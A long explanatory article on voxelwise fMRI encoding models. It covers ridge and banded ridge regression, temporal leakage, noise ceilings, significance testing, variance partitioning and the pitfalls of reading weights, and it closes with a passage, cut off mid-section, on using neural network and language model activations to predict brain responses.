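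When a model has more weights than there are scans, as in the film-clip data, ordinary regression has infinitely many solutions, but ridge regression has only one. Nunez-Elizalde describes the ridge penalty as a prior assumption that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. A voxel's weights move away from zero only as far as the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

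Ridge regression is also fast. The slow part of the formula is inverting XᵀX + αI, which doesn't involve the voxel's responses, so the computation can be shared across voxels. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that the lasso, a popular alternative that penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, lacks this advantage. On a graphics processor, fitting the category model to one participant's whole brain takes less than five minutes.

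### Choosing the penalty

Researchers choose the penalty α by cross-validation, because accuracy on the training data is always highest with no penalty. The Gallant Lab's code tries 20 penalties, from 10 to 10²⁰, each ten times the one before. For each penalty, it fits the model to 11 of the 12 training runs and predicts the responses in the remaining run, repeating this until each run has been left out once. For each voxel, it then picks the penalty with the highest average score across the 12 runs and refits the model to all 12 with that penalty.

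The range has to be this wide because the best penalty depends on the scale of both the data and the features, according to the description of *fracridge*, a software package for ridge regression. If many voxels end up with the smallest or largest penalty tested, the range may be too narrow. But the largest penalty can also be the right choice. When the features don't predict a voxel, the best prediction is always zero, and a huge penalty produces that prediction.

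### When test data overlap in time with training data

The Gallant Lab leaves out whole runs because neighboring scans resemble each other. Blood flow and film scenes both change slowly, and neighboring scans share most of their delayed features. Splitting neighboring scans between the training and test data causes temporal leakage, where the model is tested on data very similar to the data it was fitted to.

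*Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (Ahmadi, Bellec and Glatard, 2024) used a split with this problem. Six people watched three seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, which gave 69,202 scans per person, 1.49 seconds apart. The features for each scan came from a network's activations for the frames shown during the four preceding scans, so neighboring scans shared three quarters of their features. A random 90% of the scans went into the training set and the rest into the test set, so about 99% of test scans had at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. The paper is about computing speed, and its timings don't depend on the split, but its accuracy scores probably overstate how well the models would predict responses to a new episode.

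An extreme example shows how leakage inflates a score. Suppose we cut the film into ten-second stretches and give each stretch its own feature, which is 1 during that stretch and 0 otherwise. These features contain no information about what is on the screen. If we assign scans to training and test sets at random, regression will set each weight close to the average training response in that stretch, which will be close to the test responses there too. The model will therefore predict any slow change in the signal, including drifts in the scanner or in the person's breathing. On a new run, where all these features are 0, it will predict no changes in the signal. A rich feature space can inflate the score in the same way, though less visibly, because its values at each moment of the film are nearly unique.

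Leakage is likely if accuracy falls sharply when researchers hold out whole runs instead of scattered scans, or if slowly changing features unrelated to the film also predict the signal. Another sign is that the model predicts voxels in white matter or in the fluid around the brain, where a film should have little effect. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, cites work by Hadidi and colleagues in which this kind of correlation over time made models look better than they were.

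Leakage within the training data is harder to notice. If information leaks between the cross-validation splits, fitting the noise also improves predictions of the left-out scans, so the procedure tends to choose too small a penalty. The cross-validation scores are then much higher than the score on a properly separate test film.

The remedy is to hold out whole runs or, in a single long recording, to leave a gap on each side of the test data. The gap has to cover the blood response and the longest delay, and it has to be longer if the features are smoothed. For example, Huang and colleagues averaged machine-made ratings of their films over 16 seconds, so two ratings ten seconds apart were computed partly from the same numbers.

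Training and test data can still be similar when whole runs are held out. For example, a new episode of *Friends* has the same actors and apartments as the old ones. Accurate predictions of brain responses to that episode show that the model works on more *Friends*, which is a weaker result than accurate predictions for a different film.

### Separate penalties for separate feature spaces

The tutorial ends by putting the category labels and the motion-energy features into one model. With four delays, that gives 33,040 weights per voxel. Ridge regression applies the same penalty to all of them, although the two feature spaces rarely need the same one. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues explain that the best penalty depends on how many features a space has, how they correlate and how well they predict the voxel. Banded ridge regression therefore gives each feature space a penalty of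 its own:

minimize ‖y − X₁w₁ − X₂w₂‖² + α₁‖w₁‖² + α₂‖w₂‖²

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a sum of squares of 100. The first drives the voxel and has an Xᵀy of 50. The second has no relation to the voxel, but noise in the recording gives it an Xᵀy of 10.

| Penalties | Weight of the useful feature | Weight of the useless feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on both | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 on the useful one, 10,000 on the useless one | 0.45 | 0.001 |

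With a shared penalty, the first weight is always five times the second, however strong the penalty is, so suppressing the useless feature also suppresses the useful one. Even a weight as small as 0.05 can matter, because the motion-energy space has 6,555 features and the noise from thousands of small weights adds up.

If a feature space is useless for predicting a voxel, its weights add only noise to the predictions on left-out runs, so accuracy rises as that space's penalty rises. Cross-validation therefore automatically picks a very large penalty, which almost removes the space from the model for that voxel. Something similar can happen when two spaces contain the same information, because the model may do just as well with only one of them.

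Choosing a penalty for each feature space takes more work, because with 20 candidates per space, two spaces require 400 combinations and four require 160,000. The Gallant Lab's code avoids testing every combination by drawing random proportions for the feature spaces and trying a range of overall penalty strengths for each draw. The notebook makes only 20 draws to save time, and models with more spaces may need more draws. If the search is too short, the joint model may predict responses to the test film less accurately than a model fitted on just one of its feature spaces.

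In the film-clip data, banded ridge predicted more accurately than ordinary ridge. When fitted alone, the category model predicted activity in early visual areas, but in the joint model fitted with banded ridge, the categories contributed only in areas that specialize in things like faces and bodies. Motion energy accounted for the early visual and motion-sensitive areas. The next section covers how to divide a joint model's accuracy between its feature spaces.

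### Scoring against what could be predicted

The fitted model predicts each voxel's response to the test film, and the researcher compares the prediction with the average of the ten recordings. For the category model, R² reached about 0.4 in the best voxels.

The penalty affects R² and the correlation differently. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, derive the relation between them. If the predictions and the measurements have the same mean, it is

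R² = 2rγ − γ²

where γ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the measurements. Take a model whose predictions correlate with the measurements at 0.5. If the predictions vary as much as the measurements do, γ is 1 and R² is 0. If they vary half as much, R² is 0.25, the highest value possible with that correlation. A cautious model therefore gets a better R² than a bold one with the same correlation, and the penalty that maximizes one score may not maximize the other.

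Both scores are hard to interpret unless we know the highest score a model could get. An encoding model makes the same prediction every time the film is shown, so it can't predict anything that changes from one viewing to the next. Explainable variance is the share of the response variance that repeats across viewings. Suppose this share is 0.40 for the averaged test responses, and the model's R² on the same averaged responses is 0.20. The model has then explained half of the explainable variance. The 0.40 is the noise ceiling for R², and its square root, 0.63, is the noise ceiling for the correlation.

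Gallant Lab's *Compute the explainable variance* gives this formula for N recordings:

EV = (average variance of the recordings) − N/(N − 1) × (average variance of their deviations from the mean recording)

If each of ten recordings has a variance of 1 and their deviations from the mean recording have an average variance of 0.54, the explainable variance is 1 − (10/9) × 0.54 = 0.40. The factor 10/9 corrects for noise that remains in the mean recording, which makes the deviations slightly too small.

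This 0.40 isn't the same quantity as the 0.40 in the previous example. The formula gives the repeatable share of a single recording's variance, but the researcher scores the model on the average of ten recordings, which has much less noise. If each recording has a variance of 1, the ceiling for an average of N recordings is EV/(EV + (1 − EV)/N).

| Repeatable share of one recording | Repeatable share of the average of ten |
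|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 |

An R² of 0.20 on the averaged responses is half of the ceiling in the first row but 23% of the ceiling in the second. Mixing up the two columns makes a model look better than it is. For example, if the model's R² on the averaged responses is 0.50 and we divide it by 0.40 from the first column, the model appears to explain an impossible 125% of the explainable variance.

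A second method avoids this confusion. Researchers split the ten recordings into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. Since each half has only five recordings, they correct the correlation, r, with the formula 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.40, which matches the first row of the table. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero when the correlation is negative.

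In the first participant, the most reliable voxels had an explainable variance of about 0.7 by Gallant Lab's formula, and most of the reliable voxels were in visual cortex. Many other voxels had an explainable variance close to zero, as we would expect for silent film. We learn little about the features from a low score in such a voxel, because no features could have predicted its responses well. Dividing the score by a ceiling close to zero makes it even less informative. A voxel with an R² of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.02 would count as "half explained", but both numbers may be noise.

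Estimates of the noise ceiling assume that everything that differs between viewings is noise, but some differences are real changes in the brain, for example as the person gets bored with a repeated film. The ceiling is also the score for a model with the right features and unlimited training data. A real model, fitted to two hours of film with a penalty that shrinks its weights, would fall short of the ceiling even with perfect features, so the fraction of explainable variance it explains doesn't directly measure how accurate its features are.

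### Significance across many voxels

Even a useless model will score above zero in some voxels by luck. To find out how high a score can get by luck, researchers repeatedly shuffle the predictions in time and recompute R². Only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed the threshold that Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues call the noise floor. The shuffling should move blocks of consecutive scans, because shuffling single scans destroys the slow changes that make high scores by luck more common, and the threshold comes out too low.

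The first participant's recordings contain 84,038 voxels. If the model predicted none of them, about 4,200 would still pass a 5% threshold. These false positives typically appear as isolated voxels scattered all over the brain. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the voxels by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the voxel's. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/84,038, and accepts the first k voxels. The cutoff is a p-value of about 0.006 if 10,000 voxels pass, but about 0.0000006 if only one does. A thousand shuffles are far too few to establish a p-value that small.

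Selection can also happen before the test. In a separate analysis, Huang and colleagues correlated ratings of their films with activity in 114 brain regions and controlled the false discovery rate. To choose the time lag between ratings and brain responses, they tried nine lags and kept the one that gave the most regions where the correlations for human and machine ratings were both significant and had the same sign in all three films. Their count of agreeing regions is therefore the highest of nine, and the false discovery rate correction doesn't account for that.

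Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough data, an R² of 0.01 can be highly significant, so researchers should report the score as well as the p-value.

### Replication in each participant

Many fMRI studies warp all participants' brains to a common template and average the data. The voxelwise approach fits and tests a separate model for each person. Dupré la Tour and colleagues count each participant as a complete replication, so the film-clip experiment, with five participants, contains one study and four replications. Averaging can hide a failure to replicate, because one person's strong responses can produce an effect in the group map that the other four people don't show. It also blurs areas whose position differs between people. If an effect appears in only one participant but the others have equally high noise ceilings in that area, noise is unlikely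 to explain why they don't show it.

Five people are too few to estimate how common a pattern is in the population or how it changes with age. To study development, Huang and colleagues used recordings from 66 people aged 5 to 22, with only about 13 minutes of film per person. They fitted their models to the average signals of 114 regions instead of to single voxels. Two hours of film per person allow much more detailed models, but few studies can scan 66 people for that long.

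Replicating a result across participants also can't correct for peculiarities of the stimuli. All five people in the film-clip experiment saw the same clips, so the correlation between category and motion in those clips could bias all five models in the same way.

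## How can one tell which features a voxel represents?

The category model may predict a voxel's responses because the voxel responds to categories, or because it responds to movement, which is correlated with categories in film. Researchers can distinguish such explanations by comparing the accuracy of models with different features, examining the weights of one model, or dividing the accuracy of a joint model between its feature spaces.

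### Comparing feature spaces

*Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues, 2009) used the first approach to reanalyze the photograph recordings described earlier. A wavelet model predicted responses well in early visual areas and badly in higher ones, while a scene-category model did the reverse on the same photographs. Either model's success alone would be weak evidence about which features a voxel represents, because scene categories correlate with wavelet features. For example, city streets have more straight vertical edges than beaches do.

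The researchers then used their models to reconstruct what a person had seen. According to *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, they selected the images most similar to the photograph in structure and meaning. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, caution against judging such reconstructions by how realistic they look. A decoder that can output only natural images will produce natural-looking ones however little information it gets from the brain.

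*Predicting human brain activity associated with the meanings of nouns* (Mitchell et al., 2008) used a much smaller feature space. It described each noun by how often it occurs with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "taste", "run" and "fear", in a large collection of text. Fitting the model gave one map of brain activity for each verb. To predict the activity for a new noun, the model added up the 25 maps, each weighted by the noun's association with that verb. The prediction for "soup" would thus include a lot of the "eat" and "taste" maps and little of the "run" map. The predictions for new nouns were accurate, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the brain might represent concrete nouns through sensory and motor features.

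The accuracy of one model is weak evidence that a voxel represents that model's features. Even a bad model can explain significant variance, especially if it has many weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call drawing this conclusion from a single model's success the single-model-significance fallacy, and compare it to concluding from a significant linear correlation that the relation between two variables is linear. They recommend testing several models, measuring how much of the explainable variance each one explains, and testing whether the models differ significantly.

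How much we learn from comparing models also depends on which models we compare. If a model of word meaning predicts a language area's responses better than a model of letter shapes does, we learn little about how the area represents meaning. We would learn more by comparing models based on two theories of meaning, although the better model may still perform far below the noise ceiling.

### Reading weights as tuning

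Comparing feature spaces doesn't show which features within a space matter. To find out, Dupré la Tour and colleagues read the weights as the voxel's tuning, meaning the combination of features that would drive its response most strongly. But the film experiment produced too many weights to read one by one. Huth and colleagues pooled 49,685 voxels from the five participants, which gives about 85 million weights even after combining the time delays.

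They summarized these weights with principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose voxels with a large weight for "person" also tend to have a large weight for "talk" and a small one for "building". A single score could then replace the three weights with little loss of information. PCA finds the pattern of weights that accounts for the most variation between voxels, then the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each pattern, or component, is a list of 1,705 numbers, and each voxel gets a score on each component.

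To interpret the components, Huth and colleagues compared them with nine dimensions that they had defined in advance, some of them from earlier studies. These were the best matches:

| Component | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people, animals and vehicles | things that don't move, such as sky and buildings |
| 2 | people and verbs of communication | everything else |
| 3 | people, man-made objects and vehicles | nonhuman animals |
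| 4 | animals, plants, people and body parts | nonliving things |

PCA returns components even from noise, and correlations between the film labels can create patterns in the weights. Huth and colleagues therefore compared the components of the weights with components of the labels themselves. Four components estimated from the other participants' weights explained 19% of the variance in a person's weights on average, while the first four label components explained 10%. Each of the four explained more variance than the corresponding label component in four of the five participants. When the components came from a person's own weights, six to eight of them explained more than the corresponding label components.

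The four shared components don't capture everything the model has learned. Using the full set of weights, Huth and colleagues could match brain responses to the right segment of the test film 76% of the time, compared with 49% using only the four components and 1.9% by chance. None of the four captures the difference between places and other things, although several brain areas respond strongly to places. They also don't capture the real-world size of objects, which earlier work had found to matter. A distinction's absence from the first few components is therefore poor evidence that the brain ignores it.

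Huth and colleagues colored each voxel by its scores on components 2 to 4 and plotted the colors on a flattened map of the cortex. The colors changed gradually across large regions. Neighboring voxels had more similar scores on the four components than on 1,000 random sets of four dimensions, so similar signals in neighboring voxels don't fully explain the gradual change.

The maps also showed clear colors in some regions where the model predicted responses to the test film poorly, including the temporoparietal junction and medial prefrontal cortex. Huth and colleagues suspect that responses there depend on attention, which they didn't control. Any set of weights can be turned into a color, so a weight map has to be read together with a map of prediction accuracy. The model significantly predicted an average of 22% of cortical voxels, at a threshold that 1% would pass by chance.

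### The same method applied to stories

Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to language in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. Seven people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, listened to ten autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, which lasted just over two hours in total. The researchers tested the models on a separate ten-minute story, which they played twice.

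The features came from word co-occurrence, as in the study by Mitchell and colleagues, but there were 985 of them. For each word in the stories, the researchers counted how often it appeared within 15 words of each of 985 common words in a large collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments. Once these counts are adjusted for how common the words are, words with related meanings have similar numbers. The correlation between the numbers for "month" and "week" is 0.74, while that for "month" and "tall" is −0.22.

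Areas that respond to the sound of speech could appear to respond to meaning, because words with different meanings sound different. The model therefore included 41 other features for the rate of words, the rate of speech sounds and the individual sounds. The researchers discarded these features' weights after fitting. They also used the same ridge penalty for every voxel in every participant, because a stronger penalty shrinks a voxel's weights, which could look like weaker tuning in the PCA. The shared penalty was slightly too weak for four of the seven participants, so making the weights comparable probably reduced accuracy slightly.

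PCA on the 10,000 best-predicted voxels from each person gave at least four significant shared dimensions in six participants and three in the seventh. These dimensions are harder to interpret than those from the film experiment, because a weight on a feature such as co-occurrence with "above" has no obvious meaning. To interpret them, the researchers projected all 10,470 words in their vocabulary into the four-dimensional space, grouped the best-matching words into 12 clusters and named the clusters by hand. The first dimension runs from words about people and social life to words about places, numbers and physical qualities. The researchers found the third and fourth dimensions difficult to interpret.

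The study also divided the cortex into areas, using an algorithm that allows their positions to differ between people. It kept only the areas that the word-meaning features predicted better than the sound features did, 77 in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right. The algorithm treats every area as having the same tuning throughout, as Huth and colleagues acknowledge, so it would draw borders even across a smooth gradient. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, which also modeled responses to stories, found overlapping patterns spread across the cortex instead of a separate region for each category. The 140 areas are a useful summary of where tuning differs but weak evidence for sharp borders.

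### Why large weights can mislead

Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a weight describes what a feature contributes given all the other features in the model. A feature that is useless on its own can therefore have a large weight.

Suppose a voxel responds to the number of faces on the screen, and the model's two features are the number of people in view and the number facing away. The number of faces is the first minus the second, so the weights are 1 and −1. If the numbers of people facing toward and away from the camera vary independently, the number facing away doesn't predict the response by itself. But its weight is as large in magnitude as the other, so we might wrongly conclude that the sight of people's backs suppresses the voxel's response.

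The model's predictions are still correct. For two people facing away, it predicts 2 − 2 = 0, the response of a voxel that ignores backs. The mistake is to interpret one weight without the other. Predicted responses to whole scenes are safer to interpret than single weights, provided the scenes resemble the ones used for fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest the stricter remedy of interpreting only the accuracy of models and not their weights. This avoids the problem but gives up the detailed tuning maps that make encoding models attractive.

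Correlated features make it hard to tell which one a voxel represents, even when each is informative. Huth and colleagues acknowledge that a voxel might seem to respond to "talking" when it actually responds to the sight of a mouth. They argue that regression would separate the two with enough data, though some confusion may remain after two hours of film. They also argue that choosing a handful of categories in advance, as conventional experiments do, is a worse source of bias. Both arguments are reasonable, but regression can only separate features that are in the model, so more film of the same kind won't help if nobody labels mouths.

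The ridge penalty also distorts the weights of rare features by keeping them near zero, because there is little data to counteract it. In the film labels, a surgeon also counts as a person, so the predicted response to a surgeon is the sum of the weights for "person", "surgeon" and any categories in between. "Surgeon" appears only four times, compared with 282 times for "athlete" and 1,482 for "man", so the films provide little data for estimating its weight.

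As a rough illustration, suppose the penalty is 100, there is no noise and all the other weights are already correct. The model then estimates each extra weight as its true value times n/(n + 100), where n is the number of appearances. It would recover 94% of the extra weight for "man" and 74% for "athlete", but only 4% for "surgeon". It would therefore predict nearly the same response to surgeons as to people in general, even if the brain responded to them very differently. Huth and colleagues recognize this bias and argue that it affects only rare categories, pointing out that "man" and "athlete" ended up far apart. The position of "surgeon" on the map mostly reflects WordNet, and correcting this would require more film with surgeons in it.

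A penalty that favors weights of exactly zero, such as the lasso, can cause a different error. If two features are equally informative, the lasso may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, so a voxel may represent a feature whose weight is zero.

### Dividing up the explained variance

Variance partitioning measures how much accuracy a model loses when a whole feature space is left out. For example, feature space A alone might explain 0.25 of a voxel's variance, B alone 0.20, and a joint model 0.30.

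- A's unique part is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.
- B's unique part is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05.
- The shared part is 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.15.

Either space can explain the shared part of the variance, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the voxel responds to what A describes, what B describes, or something else that correlates with both.

This helps to explain why the category labels seemed to predict activity in early visual areas only until the model also included motion energy. The labels had no unique predictive information in those areas. This result alone doesn't prove that the voxels respond to motion, but decades of work on early visual areas make that much more plausible than a response to WordNet categories. The category weights show traces of the same correlation, since the first component of the film data separates things that move from things that don't, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues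 leave this component out of their tuning maps.

When two sets of features explain much of the same variance, a better remedy is to use stimuli that break the correlation between them, such as clips of sleeping animals and falling furniture. A model that had relied on the correlation would predict responses to these clips badly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas likewise consider testing a model on images from a different population more stringent than testing it on new images from the same population.

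Variance partitioning can also give a feature space a negative share of the variance, which looks impossible. If the joint model in the example overfits and explains only 0.23, B's unique part becomes 0.23 − 0.25 = −0.02. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* (Lin, Naselaris and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the usual practice of fitting all the features in one large regression. With limited data, such a model may predict worse than a model fit to only some of those features, although banded ridge reduces the problem.

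Lin and colleagues propose stacked regressions instead. They first fit a separate ridge model to each feature space, then predict the response as a weighted average of the models' predictions. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. To choose them, the researchers predict parts of the training data that they left out of the fitting, and minimize

Σ αₚα_q R_pq

Here αₚ and α_q are the weights of models p and q, and R_pq is the sum of the products of their errors. The sum over p and q includes all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. A model gets a large weight if its errors are small and differ from those of the other models.

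If the response in the example has a variance of 1, the average squared errors are 0.75 for model A and 0.80 for model B. If the average product of their errors is 0.65, the best weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the combination explains 0.29 of the variance. If the average product is 0.75, the best weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, even though B alone still explains 0.20 of the variance. The weights therefore describe how useful each model is in combination with the others, and a voxel may well respond to features in a space whose weight is zero.

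In simulations, stacking usually predicted at least as well as the best single model, and it did so in high-quality fMRI recordings where the single large regression often failed. This makes negative unique parts much less likely. If two feature spaces are identical, the software that Lin and colleagues use gives each a weight of 0.5 instead of favoring one. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of feature spaces, and ten spaces can form 1,023 combinations. Lin and colleagues' structured variance partitioning selects fewer comparisons by using known relations between the spaces, such as the order of successive processing stages.

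The product measure, another method that Dupré la Tour and colleagues list, divides the accuracy of a single joint model without leaving a shared part. The joint prediction ŷ is the sum of a part from A, ŷ_A, and a part from B, ŷ_B. If the measured response y has a mean of zero, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σy² = Σŷ(2y − ŷ)/Σy²

Replacing the first ŷ in the last expression with ŷ_A gives A's part, and replacing it with ŷ_B gives B's. The two parts always add up to the joint R². If A and B in the example are single features with a correlation of 0.51, their parts are about 0.18 and 0.12. This split is convenient for a map, but it doesn't show that half of the joint model's accuracy could come from either feature.

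The methods can disagree sharply. The table shows their results for the voxel that responds to faces, assuming that there is no noise and that the numbers of people facing toward and away from the camera vary independently and by the same amount.

| Measure | People in view | People facing away |
|---|---|---|
| R² when fitted alone | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weight in the joint model | 1 | −1 |
| Unique variance | 1.00 | 0.50 |
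| Product measure | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stacking weight | 1 | 0 |

The shared variance is 0.50 + 0 − 1.00 = −0.50. It is negative because the number of people facing away improves the prediction only by correcting the number of people in view, not because of overfitting. Stacking fits the features separately, and a model with only the number facing away explains no variance, so the stacked R² is 0.50, while the joint regression reaches 1. Stacking is safer when data are scarce, but it can't detect features that are useful only in combination with others.

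### Features that predict equally well

We could also describe the same scenes by the number of people facing the camera and the number facing away. The voxel's weights would then be 1 and 0, and it would look like a simple face detector. The two descriptions span the same space, meaning that each can be computed from the other by adding and subtracting, so they make identical predictions for every scene. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use Diedrichsen's term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a model's success that the brain uses the model's particular features.

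The ridge penalty removes some of this ambiguity. The voxel's squared weights add up to 1 in the face-detector description but 2 in the original, so the penalty affects the two differently and their predictions are no longer identical. But we could also use the sum and the difference of the numbers facing toward and away, each divided by √2. The voxel's weights would then be about 0.71 and 0.71, and their squares would again add up to 1. This change of features preserves the total for every voxel, so ridge regression makes exactly the same predictions with the new features as with the face-detector description, and the same holds for infinitely many other descriptions.

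The names of the components in the film experiment have the same weakness. PCA orders its components by how much variance they explain, but other sets of four dimensions would span the same space. So the evidence for a shared four-dimensional space is stronger than the evidence that the brain has one dimension for sociality and another for civilization.

Features can also predict well without spanning the same space as the ones the brain uses, as long as the two are systematically related. Suppose a voxel represents the numbers from 0 to 15 in binary, and responds with 1 when the "eights" digit is 1 (for 8 to 15) and with 0 otherwise. A researcher who doesn't know this uses the two decimal digits as features, so 13 becomes 1 and 3. Linear regression on these features explains 76% of the variance in the voxel's responses. If we predict the response to each number with a model fitted to the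 other 15, R² is still 0.61, so the decimal digits predict responses to new stimuli even though the voxel doesn't use them.

The 25 verbs in the study by Mitchell and colleagues could predict brain activity in the same way. A brain area might represent nouns in a form unrelated to eating or running, and verb co-occurrence would still predict its activity if similar nouns appear with similar verbs.

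Testing the binary digits as a rival feature space would settle the question for the invented voxel, because they predict its responses perfectly. Even without that rival, the gap between 0.61 and a noise ceiling of 1 would suggest that something is missing. In real recordings, limited data also contribute to the gap, and no analysis can test a feature space that nobody has thought of. In the film experiment, the category model explained at least 20% of the explainable variance in only 8% of cortical voxels, which leaves much that such a space might explain.

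## What does it show when a neural network's activations predict the brain?

Researchers designed features such as wavelets, motion energy and word categories to test ideas about the brain. They can also take features from inside a neural network trained to recognize images or predict text, and these often predict voxel responses better than designed features. But nobody chose the network's features to represent a hypothesis, so it is harder to say what we can conclude from their accuracy.

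### Activations as features

Agrawal, Stansbury and colleagues (2014), in *Pixels to Voxels*, wanted to replace hand-made labels like those in the film experiment. Labeling is slow and depends on the labeler, who might call the same picture a rose, a flower, a plant or a shrub. They instead used a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. They trained its seven layers to sort more than a million photographs into 1,000 categories.

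The trained network serves as the fixed transformation f in a linearizing model. Agrawal and colleagues fed it the photographs that people had seen in the scanner and recorded one layer's activations for each photograph. They used these activations as features in a regularized linear regression. Each of the seven layers provides a different feature space, so for each voxel they picked the layer that predicted best on a held-out part of the fitting data.

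Two people had each seen 1,260 photographs twice, for fitting the models, and another 126 photographs 12 times, for testing them. The comparison model used 19 hand-labeled categories, such as "furniture" and "water". The network predicted V1 and V2 better, unsurprisingly, because the category labels don't describe edges. In higher visual areas the two models' predictions were correlated, and the network did better in a few areas, including one that responds to bodies. A single network could therefore predict responses in a range of areas that had previously required both a wavelet model and a category model. The network still depended on human judgment, because people had labeled the photographs used to train it.

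### Comparing layers and context lengths

Another limitation of the word features in the story experiment is that they give "bank" the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, replaced them with activations from an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the previous words. They trained it to predict the next word in Reddit comments. Each of its three layers had 985 units, one for each word feature in the story experiment, so that all the encoding models had the same number of weights.

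Jain and Huth varied the context by giving the network between 0 and 19 of the words before each word. Three layers and 20 context lengths made 60 feature spaces. For each one, they fitted an encoding model to fMRI recordings from six people listening to stories, then tested it on a story they had not used for fitting.

Predictions from every layer improved with more context, but leveled off after 10 to 15 words. The second layer with a long context predicted best. Even without context, the first layer predicted better than the old word features, so part of the network's advantage came from a better description of single words. If Jain and Huth had tested only the longest context, they might have attributed all the improvement to context.

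They also gave the network the wrong context. In one test, they replaced the preceding words with random ones. In another, they gave each word the activations from a different occurrence of the same word, so "dog" in "this is my dog" might get the activations from "I saw the dog". Both changes made predictions worse, so the preceding words matter. But the tests don't show that voxels respond to how words combine, because a plain list of recent words would also predict worse if it were replaced with the wrong list.

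The best context length differed between brain areas. Auditory cortex depended less on context, according to *Brain-inspired AI inspires insights about the brain (and vice versa)*, a Neuroscience News summary of the study.

### Larger networks and more brain data

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) tested whether larger networks predict the brain better. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, which gave roughly 33,000 measurements per voxel. The networks were mostly versions of OPT, a family of transformer language models that range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the network's own adjustable weights). In a transformer, a step called attention sets how much information each word's activations take from each of the other words.

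The average correlation with held-out responses rose by about 15% between the 125-million and 30-billion versions, then stopped rising. Antonello and colleagues suspect that the number of features caused the plateau. Larger networks have wider layers, and the encoding model needs four delayed copies of every activation:

| Version of OPT | Units per layer | Features with four delays |
|---|---|---|
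| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 |

The last two versions have more features than there are measurements. If that explains the plateau, the cause is too little scanner time, and we can't conclude that the largest networks are less like the brain.

Adding brain data improved predictions far more than using larger networks did. With the smallest version of OPT, using ten times as many stories raised prediction performance by 122%. With the 30-billion-parameter version, the correlation for the best-predicted voxel was 0.82. Predictions were close to the noise ceiling in the precuneus and parts of auditory cortex, but well below it in the angular gyrus, which many researchers associate with high-level meaning.

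Later work has extended these results to electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain. In *Scale matters*, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that language models with billions of parameters predict neural activity better than those with millions. Some of their networks had been trained on the same text, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of training data. The improvement reported in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) suggests that some of what an encoding model learns from BOLD isn't specific to blood flow.

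However, a more capable language model isn't always a better predictor of the brain. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) compared networks of eight sizes at 34 points during training. Their match to the brain's language areas followed their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, found that input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a network assigns to words before processing their context, are a strong baseline for predicting fMRI. The many layers above them may therefore add less to the prediction than their size suggests.

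### Inferring what a voxel represents from a network

Even if a layer's activations predict a voxel's response perfectly, we learn only that the response follows a particular weighted sum of those activations. The response might not depend on anything else the layer contains. Antonello and colleagues therefore go further than the method supports when they write that a model that predicts responses accurately across a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain".

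We also don't know what that weighted sum means. A layer of a language model contains information about word length, topic, grammar and position in the text, and any of these could produce the fit. Researchers can narrow this down by adding features with known meanings, such as word length, to the encoding model and using variance partitioning to estimate how much of the variance explained by the layer these features also explain.

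A map of the layer that best predicts each voxel can reflect how easy the layers are to fit as well as what they represent. A layer can predict best because it has fewer units, or because the relevant information has larger values in that layer and ridge regression therefore penalizes it less. Later layers also often retain much of what earlier layers contain, so the best layer may predict only slightly better than the others, and a map that shows only the best layer hides how small the difference is.

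Some researchers have drawn conclusions about what the brain computes, as well as what information it represents. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models and found that GPT2-XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word, predicted brain activity best. On one fMRI dataset, it accounted for all of the explainable variance. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimized to predict the next word.

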